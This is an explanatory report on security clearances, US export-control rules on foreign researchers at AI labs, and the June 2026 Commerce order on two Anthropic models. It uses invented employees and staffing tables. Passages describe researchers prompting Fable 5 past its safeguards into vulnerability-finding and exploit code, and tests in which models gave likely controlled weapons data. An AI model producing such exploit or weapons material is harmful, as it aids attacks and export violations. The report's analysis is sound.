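Those averages are far above the government's targets of 75 days for the higher tier and 40 for the lower. They look worse than older figures partly because officials used to report only the fastest 90 percent of cases and now include all of them. The Performance Accountability Council reports that investigations across the government have become faster over the past year, but demand is rising. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) attributes the growing backlog partly to alerts from continuous vetting that need an investigator.

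The Government Accountability Office found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. It also found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable to establish how many agencies meet their goals, which is a reason to be careful with trends.

None of these averages is specific to people with close family abroad. Wei will probably wait longer than a colleague whose relatives all live in the United States, and the wait could reach two years or more if she has to contest a denial. Temporary eligibility could let her start sooner, but her parents' residence in China may prevent her from getting it.

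### Denials and their grounds

Denials are rare overall. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* reports that Defense Department adjudicators closed 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and denied or revoked 1,810, about 0.2 percent. Many of the closed cases were not first applications, so the denial rate for new applicants could be higher. In fiscal year 2015, the last year for which the government published denial rates for named intelligence agencies, the rates ranged from zero at the Defense Intelligence Agency to 8.5 percent at the CIA.

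Financial problems cause trouble in far more clearance cases than foreign relatives do. The 2017 column below comes from an official letter, cited by Jones, about 486 clearance denials for contractors' employees. The later columns come from ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process*, which uses data from the hearings office.

| Ground cited | 2017, to mid-October | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
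| Financial problems | 378 | 624 | 602 |
| Personal conduct, including dishonesty | 102 | 247 | 266 |
| Foreign influence | 33 | 64 | 61 |
| Foreign preference | 23 | 8 | 6 |

The columns don't show a trend, because a case can involve several grounds and the 2017 list covers only people who received an interim decision between 2014 and 2016. Hakamaa, a former background investigator, found that financial issues again outnumbered all others combined in the 627 cases the hearings office published for 2025.

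The table doesn't show how much having close family abroad hurts an applicant's chances, because nobody has published how many applicants had such family. Sixty denials a year would be trivial among 100,000 of these applicants but serious among 600. The table also omits people who withdrew and people whose employers chose a colleague with a simpler history. Since most of a frontier lab's researchers are probably foreign-born, its applicants would raise questions under Guideline B much more often than those of an ordinary defense contractor.

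### What would have to be classified

Wei and Julien's problem starts with the Secret data in their contract. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, information is classified only if the government has designated it so under the Atomic Energy Act or Executive Order 13526 on national security information. That order covers information the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A lab's own weights and training methods don't become classified just because they are valuable or dangerous. They also aren't controlled unclassified information, a lesser category, if the lab developed them for itself and keeps them in its own systems.

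A contract like the one in the example is the most limited way to bring classified work into a lab. Only staff who work with the Secret data, or who couldn't be kept from seeing or overhearing it, would need clearances. The lab could put that work in a separate building and leave its main research unclassified. Julien could still help train the next general model, subject to the export rules, which can restrict unclassified technology.

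Arnold's proposal to classify the models themselves would go much further. The government could bring a lab's research under the existing order by taking control of it or commissioning it. Otherwise Congress would probably need to pass a law for AI, as it did for nuclear information with the Atomic Energy Act.

If the government classified weights or methods as Top Secret, no Limited Access Authorization could cover them. Every foreign national on the research staff, including green card holders, would lose access to that work.

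The citizens would keep their jobs only if they could get clearances, and naturalized researchers with family in China would have the most difficulty getting them. The lab could not have had its researchers cleared in advance without an exception to the rule against building up a pool of cleared employees. At the current average, they would wait eight months for Top Secret clearances, unless they received temporary eligibility or the government gave them priority.

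## When showing technology to a foreign employee counts as an export

A person doesn't need a clearance to work on a lab's unclassified models, but export law may still limit what they can learn there. If a lab in San Francisco shows controlled technology to Julien, the French researcher on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France, although nothing has left the building. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

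Two agencies enforce the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use technology. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology. BIS defends the rule in its *Deemed Export FAQs* by arguing that nothing discloses know-how more effectively than working "side-by-side in a laboratory".

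Under the EAR, a lab may employ anyone with permission to work in the United States, even someone who once worked for an organization on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign parties under special export restrictions. But the lab may need a license to show that person some technology. The rule is stricter for a visitor on sabbatical who still works for a listed organization, because BIS treats anything the visitor learns as a transfer to the employer. The lab therefore needs a license to show the visitor any technology subject to the EAR, even if it is harmless.

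### When the EAR requires a license

Before showing Julien something, the lab has to answer four questions:

1. *Is he a foreign person?* He is, because he is a French citizen on a work visa.
2. *Does the EAR cover the material?* The deemed export rule applies to technology, meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and to source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It leaves out object code, the form that a computer runs. The EAR also excludes published information and fundamental research.
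3. *Would the lab need a license to send the same material to France?* That depends mainly on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a number and the reasons for controlling it.
4. *Does a license exception apply?* Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive certain technology without a license.

If the lab would need a license for France and no exception applies, it must get one before Julien sees the material.

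Universities avoid most of these restrictions because the EAR doesn't cover fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A company's proprietary research doesn't qualify, so more of the frontier labs' work comes under the EAR as they publish less.

A lab doesn't need a license to share most technology that isn't on the US export control list with foreign staff. The list currently has no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models, but it could still cover a more specialized model. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that export lists can cover AI models, algorithms and training data as software or technology if they meet the listed specifications.

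Labs that design their own chips have a more familiar problem, since chip technology has had its own entries on the export control list for many years. *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, older guidance from BIS, includes standard conditions for foreign employees who work on semiconductors. One condition bars access to "neutral network technology", presumably a misprint of "neural network technology".

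### What counts as a release

A lab can release technology without handing it over, by letting a foreign person inspect equipment that reveals how the technology works or by explaining it to them in conversation or in writing. Showing them a sketch on a whiteboard is enough if it contains controlled information.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) cites a 2016 BIS rule under which merely being able to access technology isn't a release, because potential access doesn't reveal the technology. The State Department took the same position on the ITAR in the Federal Register (2016), adding that a release occurs once a foreign person actually accesses the data.

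The ITAR is stricter about passwords. Under the text reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database, a company needs authorization before it gives a foreign person a password or key that can unlock encrypted technical data. "Technical data" is the ITAR's term for controlled information about military items, and it includes software directly related to them. If the lab had a contract to work on missile guidance, it would need authorization before giving Julien the password to the encrypted drawings, even if he promised never to open them.

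The law probably distinguishes between the kinds of access that researchers at an AI lab have to a model. Someone who types questions into a chat window never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, so the Harvard essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the model. It adds that people can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the EAR leaves object code out of the deemed export rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

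The essay concludes that letting a foreign employee work directly with the weights probably is a release of technology, since the weights and the architecture together make up the whole working model. Whether the lab then needs a license depends on whether export controls cover those weights.

### How each set of rules picks a country

Shirin, another invented employee, was born in Tehran and became a Canadian citizen in 2015 while keeping her Iranian citizenship. She now works in California on a visa. The EAR and the ITAR have different rules for where an export to her counts as going.

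BIS's current regulation, *§ 734.13 Export*, treats a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". For Shirin, that is Canada. If she had been born in Toronto and acquired Iranian citizenship in 2015, it would be Iran, even though she would hold the same two passports.

Permanent residency can also take precedence over an earlier citizenship. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain, whom it treats as British for as long as the residency lasts, including on visits to the United States. By the same reasoning, a Chinese citizen who moved to a US lab from Toronto and kept Canadian permanent residency would count as Canadian. In uncertain cases, such as when a person may have links to missile or nuclear programs, a company can ask BIS to decide which country the person has stronger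 ties to, based on family, profession, finances and employment.

Unlike the EAR, the ITAR treats a release as an export to every country where the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". For Shirin, that means both Canada and Iran. The rule includes citizenships that a person has given up, though lawyers often shorten it to "every citizenship". Permanent residency counts only if the person still has it. A physicist who replaced Chinese citizenship with British citizenship 20 years ago counts as British under the EAR and as both British and Chinese under the ITAR.

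In February 2022, the State Department proposed counting only current citizenship and permanent residency rather than former ones, according to Thompson Hine's *DDTC Proposes Amendments to International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022). The department had concluded from several years' experience that a former status shouldn't automatically count, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*. But the May 2025 copy of the regulation in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50* does not include the change.

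Neither test uses birthplace as such. A person born in China to French parents, who has only ever been a French citizen, counts as French under both.

### Applying for a license for one employee

Mei is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, and the lab wants her to join its chip-design team. Some of the team's technology is on the Commerce Control List and would need a license for export to China, so the lab has to apply to BIS before she can work with it.

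BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one person per application, and BIS sends back any that list more. If the lab wants to move five Chinese engineers to the team, it has to file five applications. Each needs copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorization, and a technology control plan, which is the company's written procedure for who may access the technology and under what safeguards.

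The lab also has to write a letter explaining which technology Mei will receive, in what form and at what address. The letter must describe her job in detail, including which products she will work on, what improvements the lab expects from her and how she will interact with colleagues who have the same access. BIS warns that "for research purposes" does not adequately describe how she will use the technology. This could be difficult for a lab that hires good people before deciding what they will work on.

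Mei's resume needs much more detail than the lab would have asked for when it hired her. It must list her place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residency, all her degrees and jobs in order, her research and publications, and any military service, including her rank and duties. She must explain gaps in her education or employment. She can also list family and property in the United States. BIS uses the resume to judge the risk that she would pass the technology to someone else.

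The lab may have to raise the need for an export license before she arrives. JD Supra's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications* explains that employers sponsoring a foreign employee for an H-1B must tell the immigration authorities about that need.

According to BIS's guidelines, application reviews have fixed time limits and missing information causes delays, but the guidelines give no typical waiting time. As Just Security explains, the lab must keep Mei away from the controlled work while the application is pending. It can give her other work, but it can't let her sit in on the team's design meetings if people discuss the listed technology there.

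BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. It also considers its licensing policy for the technology. According to the older guidance, BIS reviews the release as it would an actual export to the employee's home country. Mei's excellent record may therefore count for less than the government's view of sending chip technology to China.

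If BIS approves, Mei must certify in writing that she understands the conditions and will get any required authorization before passing the technology on. The license lasts only while she has a valid visa and permission to work. Each year the lab must report whether her immigration or job status has changed. If she leaves, the lab must give the reason, if known, including whether she has joined another employer or is leaving the country.

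BIS's older standard conditions went further, limiting the license to two years and to the minimum technology the employee needed for the job. The company needed new approval for anything else. Frontier lab researchers often move between projects, so such conditions could require a new application with each move.

A green card would end the process, since the lab would no longer need a license for her.

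### The ITAR's policy of denial for Chinese nationals

Just Security reports that the ITAR has a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals, so the lab would have almost no chance of getting a license to show Mei technical data about a weapon. Her skills and record would be unlikely to change that.

The ITAR counts former citizenships, so showing technical data to the physicist who gave up Chinese citizenship for British would still count as an export to China. The policy could therefore also affect him. It would not affect Wei, who is now a US citizen.

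A capable AI model may be able to write controlled information on request. If that information existed only in defense contractors' files, the export rule would matter little here, because most AI researchers never work on weapons.

### When a model's answer is controlled data

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that export law defines controlled information by its content. If a document contains the information needed to build a controlled missile part, it makes no legal difference whether an engineer wrote it, someone copied it from a blueprint or an AI model generated it. A model's answer can therefore be technology under the EAR or technical data under the ITAR, even if the model itself isn't on a control list.

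The Law Reform Institute tested whether models already produce such answers, working with an ITAR expert who had helped the State Department decide which items the regulations cover. The testers asked publicly available models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely count as technical data in at least one category.

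These results are a proof of concept. The institute hasn't disclosed which categories it tested, to avoid giving others a guide, and nobody built the items to see whether the instructions worked. The lack of testing also matters for the legal argument, because a wrong blueprint is arguably not information "necessary" to build anything. Newer models are more likely to get the details right. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all disclosed models whose biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts.

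Models learn largely from public text, and both sets of regulations exclude public information. Khawam and Schnabel accept that this exclusion covers many of a model's answers, but they give three reasons why it can't cover all of them. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. Some of its training text may not meet the legal tests for public information, particularly under the ITAR, which recognizes only certain channels such as bookstores, libraries and open conferences. And a reply to one user isn't a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

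The second reason may be weaker than it looks for facts that are easy to find in a library, but the first is hard to dismiss. An advanced model is valuable partly because it can work out things that are not in its sources, so an answer can be new even if every fact behind it is public.

The theory also avoids the difficulty over potential access. Someone who merely has an account on a powerful model hasn't received any controlled data, but a release has clearly occurred once they read an answer that contains it. The Harvard essay attributes a similar idea to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who has suggested that individual outputs could count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop controlled items.

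A lab is most likely to run into this during weapons-related safety tests. Suppose a tester checks whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it for the steps to produce a dangerous pathogen, perhaps using a version without the safeguards planned for public release. Technology for developing or producing controlled biological agents is on the Commerce Control List, so if the model gives a correct and unpublished method, the lab has released that technology to the tester. No export takes place if Wei runs the test, but if Mei runs it, the lab may have exported the method to China without a license.

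Nobody can be sure before the test what the model will write. Classifying a single answer can take an expert hours, and the answer may fall under the ITAR, in which case Mei's nationality would rule out a license. Good testers make the problem worse because their job is to draw out the most dangerous information the model can produce.

Khawam and Schnabel think the company that develops a closed model and gives people access to it is the exporter. Civil penalties don't depend on intent, so a lab couldn't escape liability just by showing that it hadn't expected the model's answer. They write that neither agency has issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. A lab's lawyers therefore have to choose between a cautious reading that keeps some staff out of tests and a relaxed one that risks a violation.

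Their later article for Just Security suggests that labs might need to keep certain employees, such as Chinese nationals, out of work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, while letting them use the models for everything else. This seems workable for a dedicated testing team. It would work less well for an internal model that hundreds of researchers can question about anything, because any of them could obtain controlled data by asking for it. The article also suggests that labs record what employees ask and what the model answers, which would help them find violations but wouldn't prevent the first one.

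### How the January 2025 rule treated foreign staff

The Biden administration wrote the first export control on AI model weights in January 2025, as part of a broader rule on AI chips and models. The rule added an entry to the Commerce Control List for the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations, unless those weights were public.

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* summarizes the rule's terms. A company would have needed a license to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally have approved exports to a group of close allies and refused them elsewhere. But the rule required no license for releases to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in those allied countries, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* calls Tier 1.

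This exemption depended on where the employer was based, not on the employee's citizenship. A US lab could have let Mei work with its weights without applying for a license, but it would almost certainly have been denied one to send the same file to Beijing. Contractors and short-term visitors might not have qualified. The exemption covered only the weights, not chip technology or a model's answers about weapons.

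The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes the rule as being under a policy of non-enforcement, which has much the same effect as rescission for a lab deciding whom to put on a project. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the government kept the underlying legal authority. In June 2026 the government used that authority against two Anthropic models, and its first letter covered the company's own foreign staff.

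### Five employees under three sets of rules

The last two members of the invented team are Priya, an Indian citizen with a green card, and Oliver, a British citizen on a work visa. Suppose the lab wants to give each employee classified information, technology on the Commerce Control List, or technical data about a weapon. The table shows the usual outcome under each set of rules.

| Employee | Security clearance | EAR | ITAR |
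|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, US citizen born in China | Can apply, though parents in China may delay or prevent approval | No license needed | No license needed |
| Priya, Indian citizen with a green card | Not eligible | No license needed | No license needed |
| Oliver, British citizen on a work visa | Not eligible | License only if the technology needs one for Britain and no exception applies | License needed unless an exemption applies |
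| Mei, Chinese citizen on an H-1B | Not eligible | License if the technology needs one for China; no exception like those for partner countries | License needed; the policy is to deny it |
| Shirin, Iranian citizen who later became Canadian, on a work visa | Not eligible | Treated as an export to Canada | Treated as an export to both Canada and Iran; denial likely |

Export law ignores Wei's parents, who could be the main obstacle to a clearance.

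Oliver's British citizenship alone wouldn't qualify him for the ITAR exemption for Britain and Australia, which covers transfers between "authorized users" (Federal Register, 2024). The lab might be able to put Shirin on the chip team without applying for a license, because the EAR treats her as Canadian. Under ITAR, though, the State Department has a policy of denial for Iran too, and would probably refuse to let her see technical data about a missile.

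Each set of rules also applies only to people who need the restricted information, so it affects fewer people than its column suggests. If 30 foreign persons at a lab work on listed chip technology or weapons-related tests, current export rules might require the lab to reassign those 30 or seek licenses for them. The number would rise sharply if the government added the weights or training methods of general models to a control list without exempting employees.

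## The June 2026 order on foreign nationals and two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days and covered foreign employees in Anthropic's US offices. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

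### The weeks before the letter

Officials had already discussed barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, according to a report by The Information that Just Security summarizes. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order on AI. That order invited developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any plan for a licensing system. A few days later, a presidential memorandum offered the labs help with vetting their staff, which suggested that the government expected them to keep employing foreigners.

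Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to block most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations for defending their systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

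### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required a license to send or release either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", threatened criminal and civil penalties, and gave no end date.

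The order was technically a license requirement, not a ban, because Anthropic could have applied for permission. But it would normally have had to apply separately for each employee.

Commerce could act this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without public notice. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had no interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, did not have to approve it.

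The letter was also much broader than ordinary export rules. Under the deemed export rule, whether an employer needs a license usually depends on the employee's country. Oliver, the invented British employee, can often see technology that Mei, his Chinese colleague, can't, but the June letter treated them alike. It relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using that regulation against every foreign person in the world.

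### What it meant for green card holders

The same evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described an order to cut off "any foreign national", including "foreign national Anthropic employees". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, referred to the company's "non-citizen employees". A green card holder who read either account could reasonably have concluded that the order applied to them.

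The letter used the narrower term "foreign person", which Harvard Law Review interprets as the export regulations define it. Rozenshtein likewise interprets the controls as covering only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Under that regulatory definition, Priya, the Indian citizen with a green card, could have kept using the models without a license, and so could a scientist with asylum. Oliver, Mei and Shirin (the Iranian-born Canadian on a work visa) would have needed one.

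This confusion led to at least one false rumor, that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, had lost access to the company's best models because of his passport. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, he has a green card, so the order did not apply to him. The article's headline still repeated the rumor.

If Anthropic's research staff resembles the estimate given earlier for US frontier labs, the order covered somewhere between 10 and 60 percent of it.

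### Why Anthropic shut off the models for everyone

Anthropic disabled both models for all users that night. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people don't state their nationality when they sign up for an AI model and can easily disguise their location. Even an accurate location would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign persons inside the United States.

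This explanation is convincing about customers but less so about employees, because Anthropic could have used its hiring records to roughly identify which employees needed licenses.

Enforcing that list would have been harder. Greenberg Traurig warns companies that foreign employees may use a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools, coding software or AI agents that pass requests to it. A lab could hardly find and block all of those routes in 90 minutes, but with a few weeks' notice it could probably apply a nationality rule to its own staff. Applying one to hundreds of millions of customers would have required identity checks that Anthropic did not have.

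### The effect on Anthropic's staff

The best account of the mood inside Anthropic is a New York Times report, which longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026) reproduces in part. Employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and later that someone had found a serious vulnerability. Six days after the letter, the company's roughly 3,000 employees still had few answers and said they were in a holding pattern. In the quoted chat messages, employees mostly express confusion, though some ask what to tell clients or whether the government is bullying the company, and none mentions a visa or a stalled project.

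Just Security confirms that the shutdown cut off Anthropic's foreign-person employees from the models. Anthropic has not publicly said whether employees who were US persons could still use the models internally, or described any project that the order delayed.

Rozenshtein warned that the order might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic still managed to train a new filter before the controls ended. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also flags more harmless requests. Anthropic has not said who built the filter or whether the company could have finished it sooner with its full staff.

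The order also left foreign employees with access to Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, because it named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A rule covering every frontier model, including those still in training, would disrupt far more research. On the night of the shutdown, Albergotti (2026) argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that such a policy might even make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them at all the major labs. That overstates the effect, since a lab could apply for licenses or continue with US persons alone, though either could slow it down badly.

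### Reaction at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI's leaders worried that they could be next. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff on Slack that weekend that much about the situation was still unknown, and that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. This account, from The Information by way of The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), fits the earlier report that companies had lobbied against limits on foreign staff.

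The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies using Anthropic's models to work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could access those models, and to prepare for controls on other developers' models. The order could therefore create work for software companies that employ foreign engineers, even if they have never trained a model.

Critics focused on how the order contradicted the government's aim of staying ahead of China. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" because the administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China while denying Britons the best US models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at US labs to return to China.

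### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown met with Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

Pressure also came from outside the talks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether other companies' models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers or intended to. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce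 had exceeded its authority.

Lutnick partly relented on June 26. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions and removed the license requirement for those institutions' "foreign national employees" and for Anthropic's own. The Mythos 5 limit on Anthropic's foreign staff had lasted 14 days. The government had replaced a test of each person's nationality with a list of approved organizations.

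Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the second letter did not change the rules for Fable 5. For the next four days, a foreign employee at Anthropic could legally use Mythos 5 but still needed a license for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. This difference makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about releasing Fable 5 to the public, since it would make no sense as a precaution against employees.

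The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, warn it quickly about ways to bypass safeguards, expand joint research and help develop a common industry standard. None of these published commitments concerns the citizenship of Anthropic's staff. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

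The government can impose such controls again. In his second letter, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick did not explain in his first letter why the restrictions were necessary. Sacks later said that Amazon's technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Neither Sacks nor Kessler accused Anthropic's employees of anything.

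Some officials may also have had employees in mind. A Bloomberg analysis in Insurance Journal connects the order to growing concern in Washington about insider threats and the theft of model weights. But the connection rests on timing, and the government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff before it restored public access. If employees had been the main worry, it would probably have restored public access first.

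Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor vulnerabilities and did not unlock the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the code that exploited one of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security and read Amazon's paper, told the Wall Street Journal that "it's not a jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards).

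Even if Sacks was right about the danger, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address it. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign one, and the R Street Institute notes that nothing in the order stopped a US person from forwarding the model's answers abroad. Commerce probably relied on nationality because the power it had available was export law, which restricts foreign persons. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to their own company's models because of a flaw in a public product, though the flaw had nothing to do with them.

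### Resignations and hiring

The episode shows that a nationality rule can affect a lab's staff within hours, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such a rule would make researchers leave. Nobody seems to have documented a resignation over the order, but few people could have found a new job in 18 days, and Anthropic's staff had reasons to wait. The company called the order a misunderstanding and was in talks with the government almost daily. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which may have given employees with shares a reason to stay.

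Any effect on hiring would be even harder to see. A researcher in London or Beijing who decided in June not to apply to a US lab would not appear in any public record, and many researchers who started work in July had accepted their offers before the order. A later fall in applications to Anthropic could also be due to the company's public fight with the Pentagon. To test Marcus's prediction, someone would have to track Chinese-born researchers at several labs for a year or more and compare their departures with those before June 2026.

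## What nationality limits would do to hiring and retention

The June 2026 order was too brief to test how a nationality rule would affect a lab's staff, but simple arithmetic can show how many people such a rule would cut off from their work. It is harder to estimate how many of them would then leave, because most of the evidence concerns visas, which are a different kind of restriction.

### A lab with 1,000 researchers

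Imagine a frontier lab with this research staff:

- 340 US citizens by birth
- 210 naturalized citizens, such as Wei
- 150 green card holders, such as Priya
- 300 people on visas, such as Oliver and Mei

These numbers are assumptions, since no lab has published its own breakdown. They make 66 percent of the staff foreign-born and 30 percent foreign persons, which fits the ranges estimated earlier. Suppose also that 40 percent of the 450 non-citizens are nationals of countries on a government list of security threats, most of them Chinese, and that 100 of the researchers hold the most sensitive roles, such as handling the weights, with the same mix of backgrounds as the whole staff.

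The table shows how many people would keep their current access under four possible rules. The first three apply to all of the lab's research. The fourth reserves the 100 sensitive roles for citizens and does not restrict the others.

| Group | Staff | Citizens only | US persons only | No nationals of listed countries | Citizens only in sensitive roles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Citizens by birth | 340 | 340 | 340 | 340 | 340 |
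| Naturalized citizens | 210 | 210 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Green card holders | 150 | 0 | 150 | 90 | 135 |
| Visa holders | 300 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 270 |
| **Keep access** | **1,000** | **550** | **700** | **820** | **955** |
| **Lose access** | | **450** | **300** | **180** | **45** |

A citizens-only rule for the whole lab would exclude ten times as many people as the same rule for sensitive roles. Under the narrower rule, the lab could fill the 45 vacant roles from the 495 citizens who work elsewhere in the lab, if enough of them had the skills, and move the 45 displaced researchers into those citizens' old jobs. Under the broader rules, the people who lost access would have no other research at the lab to move to.

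In the citizens-only column, every citizen keeps access. If the rule also required a security clearance and a third of the naturalized citizens failed to get one, another 70 people would lose access, bringing the total to 520.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows how many people would lose access as one assumption changes at a time. In the rows that change the number of foreign-born researchers, the shares of naturalized citizens, green card holders and visa holders among them stay the same.

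| Change to the example | Citizens only | US persons only | No nationals of listed countries | Citizens only in sensitive roles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 450 | 300 | 180 | 45 |
| 500 foreign-born researchers | 341 | 227 | 136 | 34 |
| 800 foreign-born researchers | 545 | 364 | 218 | 55 |
| Settled staff: 400 naturalized, 160 with green cards, 100 on visas | 260 | 100 | 104 | 26 |
| Recent arrivals: 40 naturalized, 70 with green cards, 550 on visas | 620 | 550 | 248 | 62 |
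| 20 percent of non-citizens from listed countries | 450 | 300 | 90 | 45 |
| 50 percent of non-citizens from listed countries | 450 | 300 | 225 | 45 |
| 300 sensitive roles | 450 | 300 | 180 | 135 |

Immigration status affects losses under a US-persons rule more than the foreign-born share does. Raising the number of foreign-born researchers from 500 to 800 increases losses from 227 to 364. Keeping that number at 660 but replacing settled staff with recent arrivals increases them from 100 to 550. Two labs with the same foreign-born share could therefore lose very different numbers of researchers.

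At the lab with the settled staff, a ban on nationals of listed countries would exclude 104 people, slightly more than the 100 a US-persons rule would exclude, because the ban would also apply to Chinese green card holders. If the ban exempted US persons, only 40 people there would lose access.

The effect of the fourth rule depends mostly on how a sensitive role is defined. A lab might need only 100 people to handle weights, but if the government counted everyone who can query an unreleased model, nearly the whole research staff could qualify, and the rule would then amount to the citizens-only rule.

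### Costs that a headcount misses

Suppose the lab assigns its 1,000 researchers at random to 125 teams of eight. A ban on nationals of listed countries would take access from 18 percent of the researchers, but only about 26 teams would keep all their members. A US-persons rule would leave about seven teams whole, and a citizens-only rule probably just one. In practice, people from the same country may cluster in particular teams. That would leave more teams whole, but the others would lose several members at once.

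When one member of a team loses access, everyone on the team has to change how they work. If Mei can't see the design of the next model, her colleagues have to keep it out of shared documents and any meeting she attends. When she asks why an experiment failed, they may have to leave out the real reason. Some teams would probably find it easier to stop working with her.

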